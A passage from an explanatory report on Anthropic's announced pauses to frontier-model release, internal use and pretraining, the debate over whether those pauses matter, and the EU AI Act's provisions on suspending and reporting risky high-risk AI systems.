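| What Anthropic held back | Stated condition for going ahead | Stated date |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, reach the standard it thinks more capable models need | None |
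| Full internal use of one frontier model | None; Anthropic limited its use while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls | None |
| Pretraining, the first stage of training, of its next model | It is satisfied with its progress on security and alignment | January 2027 at the earliest |

Some news reports confused the first restriction with the third. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applies the six weeks and the January review to the public release. The essay itself, as quoted by StanislavKrym, applies the six weeks to pretraining, which Anthropic moved "from November to January". Scripps News and BusinessToday's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* also report the two measures separately. The release pause therefore has no announced review date. Customers could still use existing Claude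 models during the pause.

Amodei presents the pretraining delay as a precaution and says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted it. He gives a similar reason for the release pause, saying Anthropic found its classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. None of the conditions includes a number, so nobody outside the company can tell from them what share of harmful requests a classifier must catch before the release can go ahead, or how Anthropic will judge in January whether its security is good enough.

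Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see when pretraining starts. According to the post, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock listing. The author accepts that the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic still decides alone when the work is good enough. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

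Supporters reply that Anthropic made other sacrifices alongside the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post argues that such a public statement makes cheating risky, because an employee would probably expose it. Outside evaluators could check the dates and the reasons for restarting without relying on whistleblowers. Johnson reports that Anthropic has embedded evaluators from METR and two other organisations with "employee-like access", although thezvi says that the access AI companies have given so far falls short of that promise.

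*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls Dario's essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. Lifland would prefer a pause in AI research while governments negotiate an international agreement. Using a model, his group estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland's group estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept doing so.

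These estimates come from a model with very uncertain inputs, and they don't measure what the delay was mainly meant to achieve. A delay that slows progress by two days could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model weights much harder to steal. The length of the delay is also poor evidence of its value. To demonstrate its value, Anthropic would have to show what its security and alignment tests found before and after.

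Amodei argues in the essay that the big technology companies' voluntary promises are not enough. He wants a law that would let the government block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act already imposes a duty to stop on some operators. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that scores people's creditworthiness or helps to diagnose disease. The retailer's support assistant would probably not be in this group. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work.

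| Provision | Who must act | When | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20 | Provider | It has reason to consider that the system breaks the Act's requirements | Immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform distributors and deployers |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | It has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed | Suspend use, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay |
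| Article 72 | Provider | Throughout the system's lifetime | Collect and analyse data on its performance under a written monitoring plan |
| Article 73 | Provider | It learns of a serious incident | Report it to the authorities within a fixed number of days |

Suppose a hospital notices that its software has begun to miss brain bleeds. Under Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act, the hospital must suspend the software once it has reason to think that normal use may endanger patients' health, safety or fundamental rights, even without proof that the software has become worse. But the Act borrows its definition of a risk from EU product law, under which the potential harm must go beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for the product's purpose. Two hospitals with the same data could judge that differently.

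Article 73 is more exact, requiring a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, and at most 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not investigate in ways that alter the system and could obscure the cause.

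None of the four provisions sets a numerical stop boundary, and their only numbers are the reporting deadlines. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, but lets the provider choose the values. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy, which gives a deployer a figure to compare with its own results. A provider could write a stop boundary into its Article 72 monitoring plan, and a hospital could ask for one before it buys the software.

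Operators have longer to prepare than the original Act allowed. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter from the other two, but they cover only high-risk systems, so in practice they depend on the same dates. The hospital's duty under the Act to suspend its brain-bleed software would therefore begin in August 2028. Until then it has to rely on its own rules and on medical device law, which already requires manufacturers to report serious incidents.
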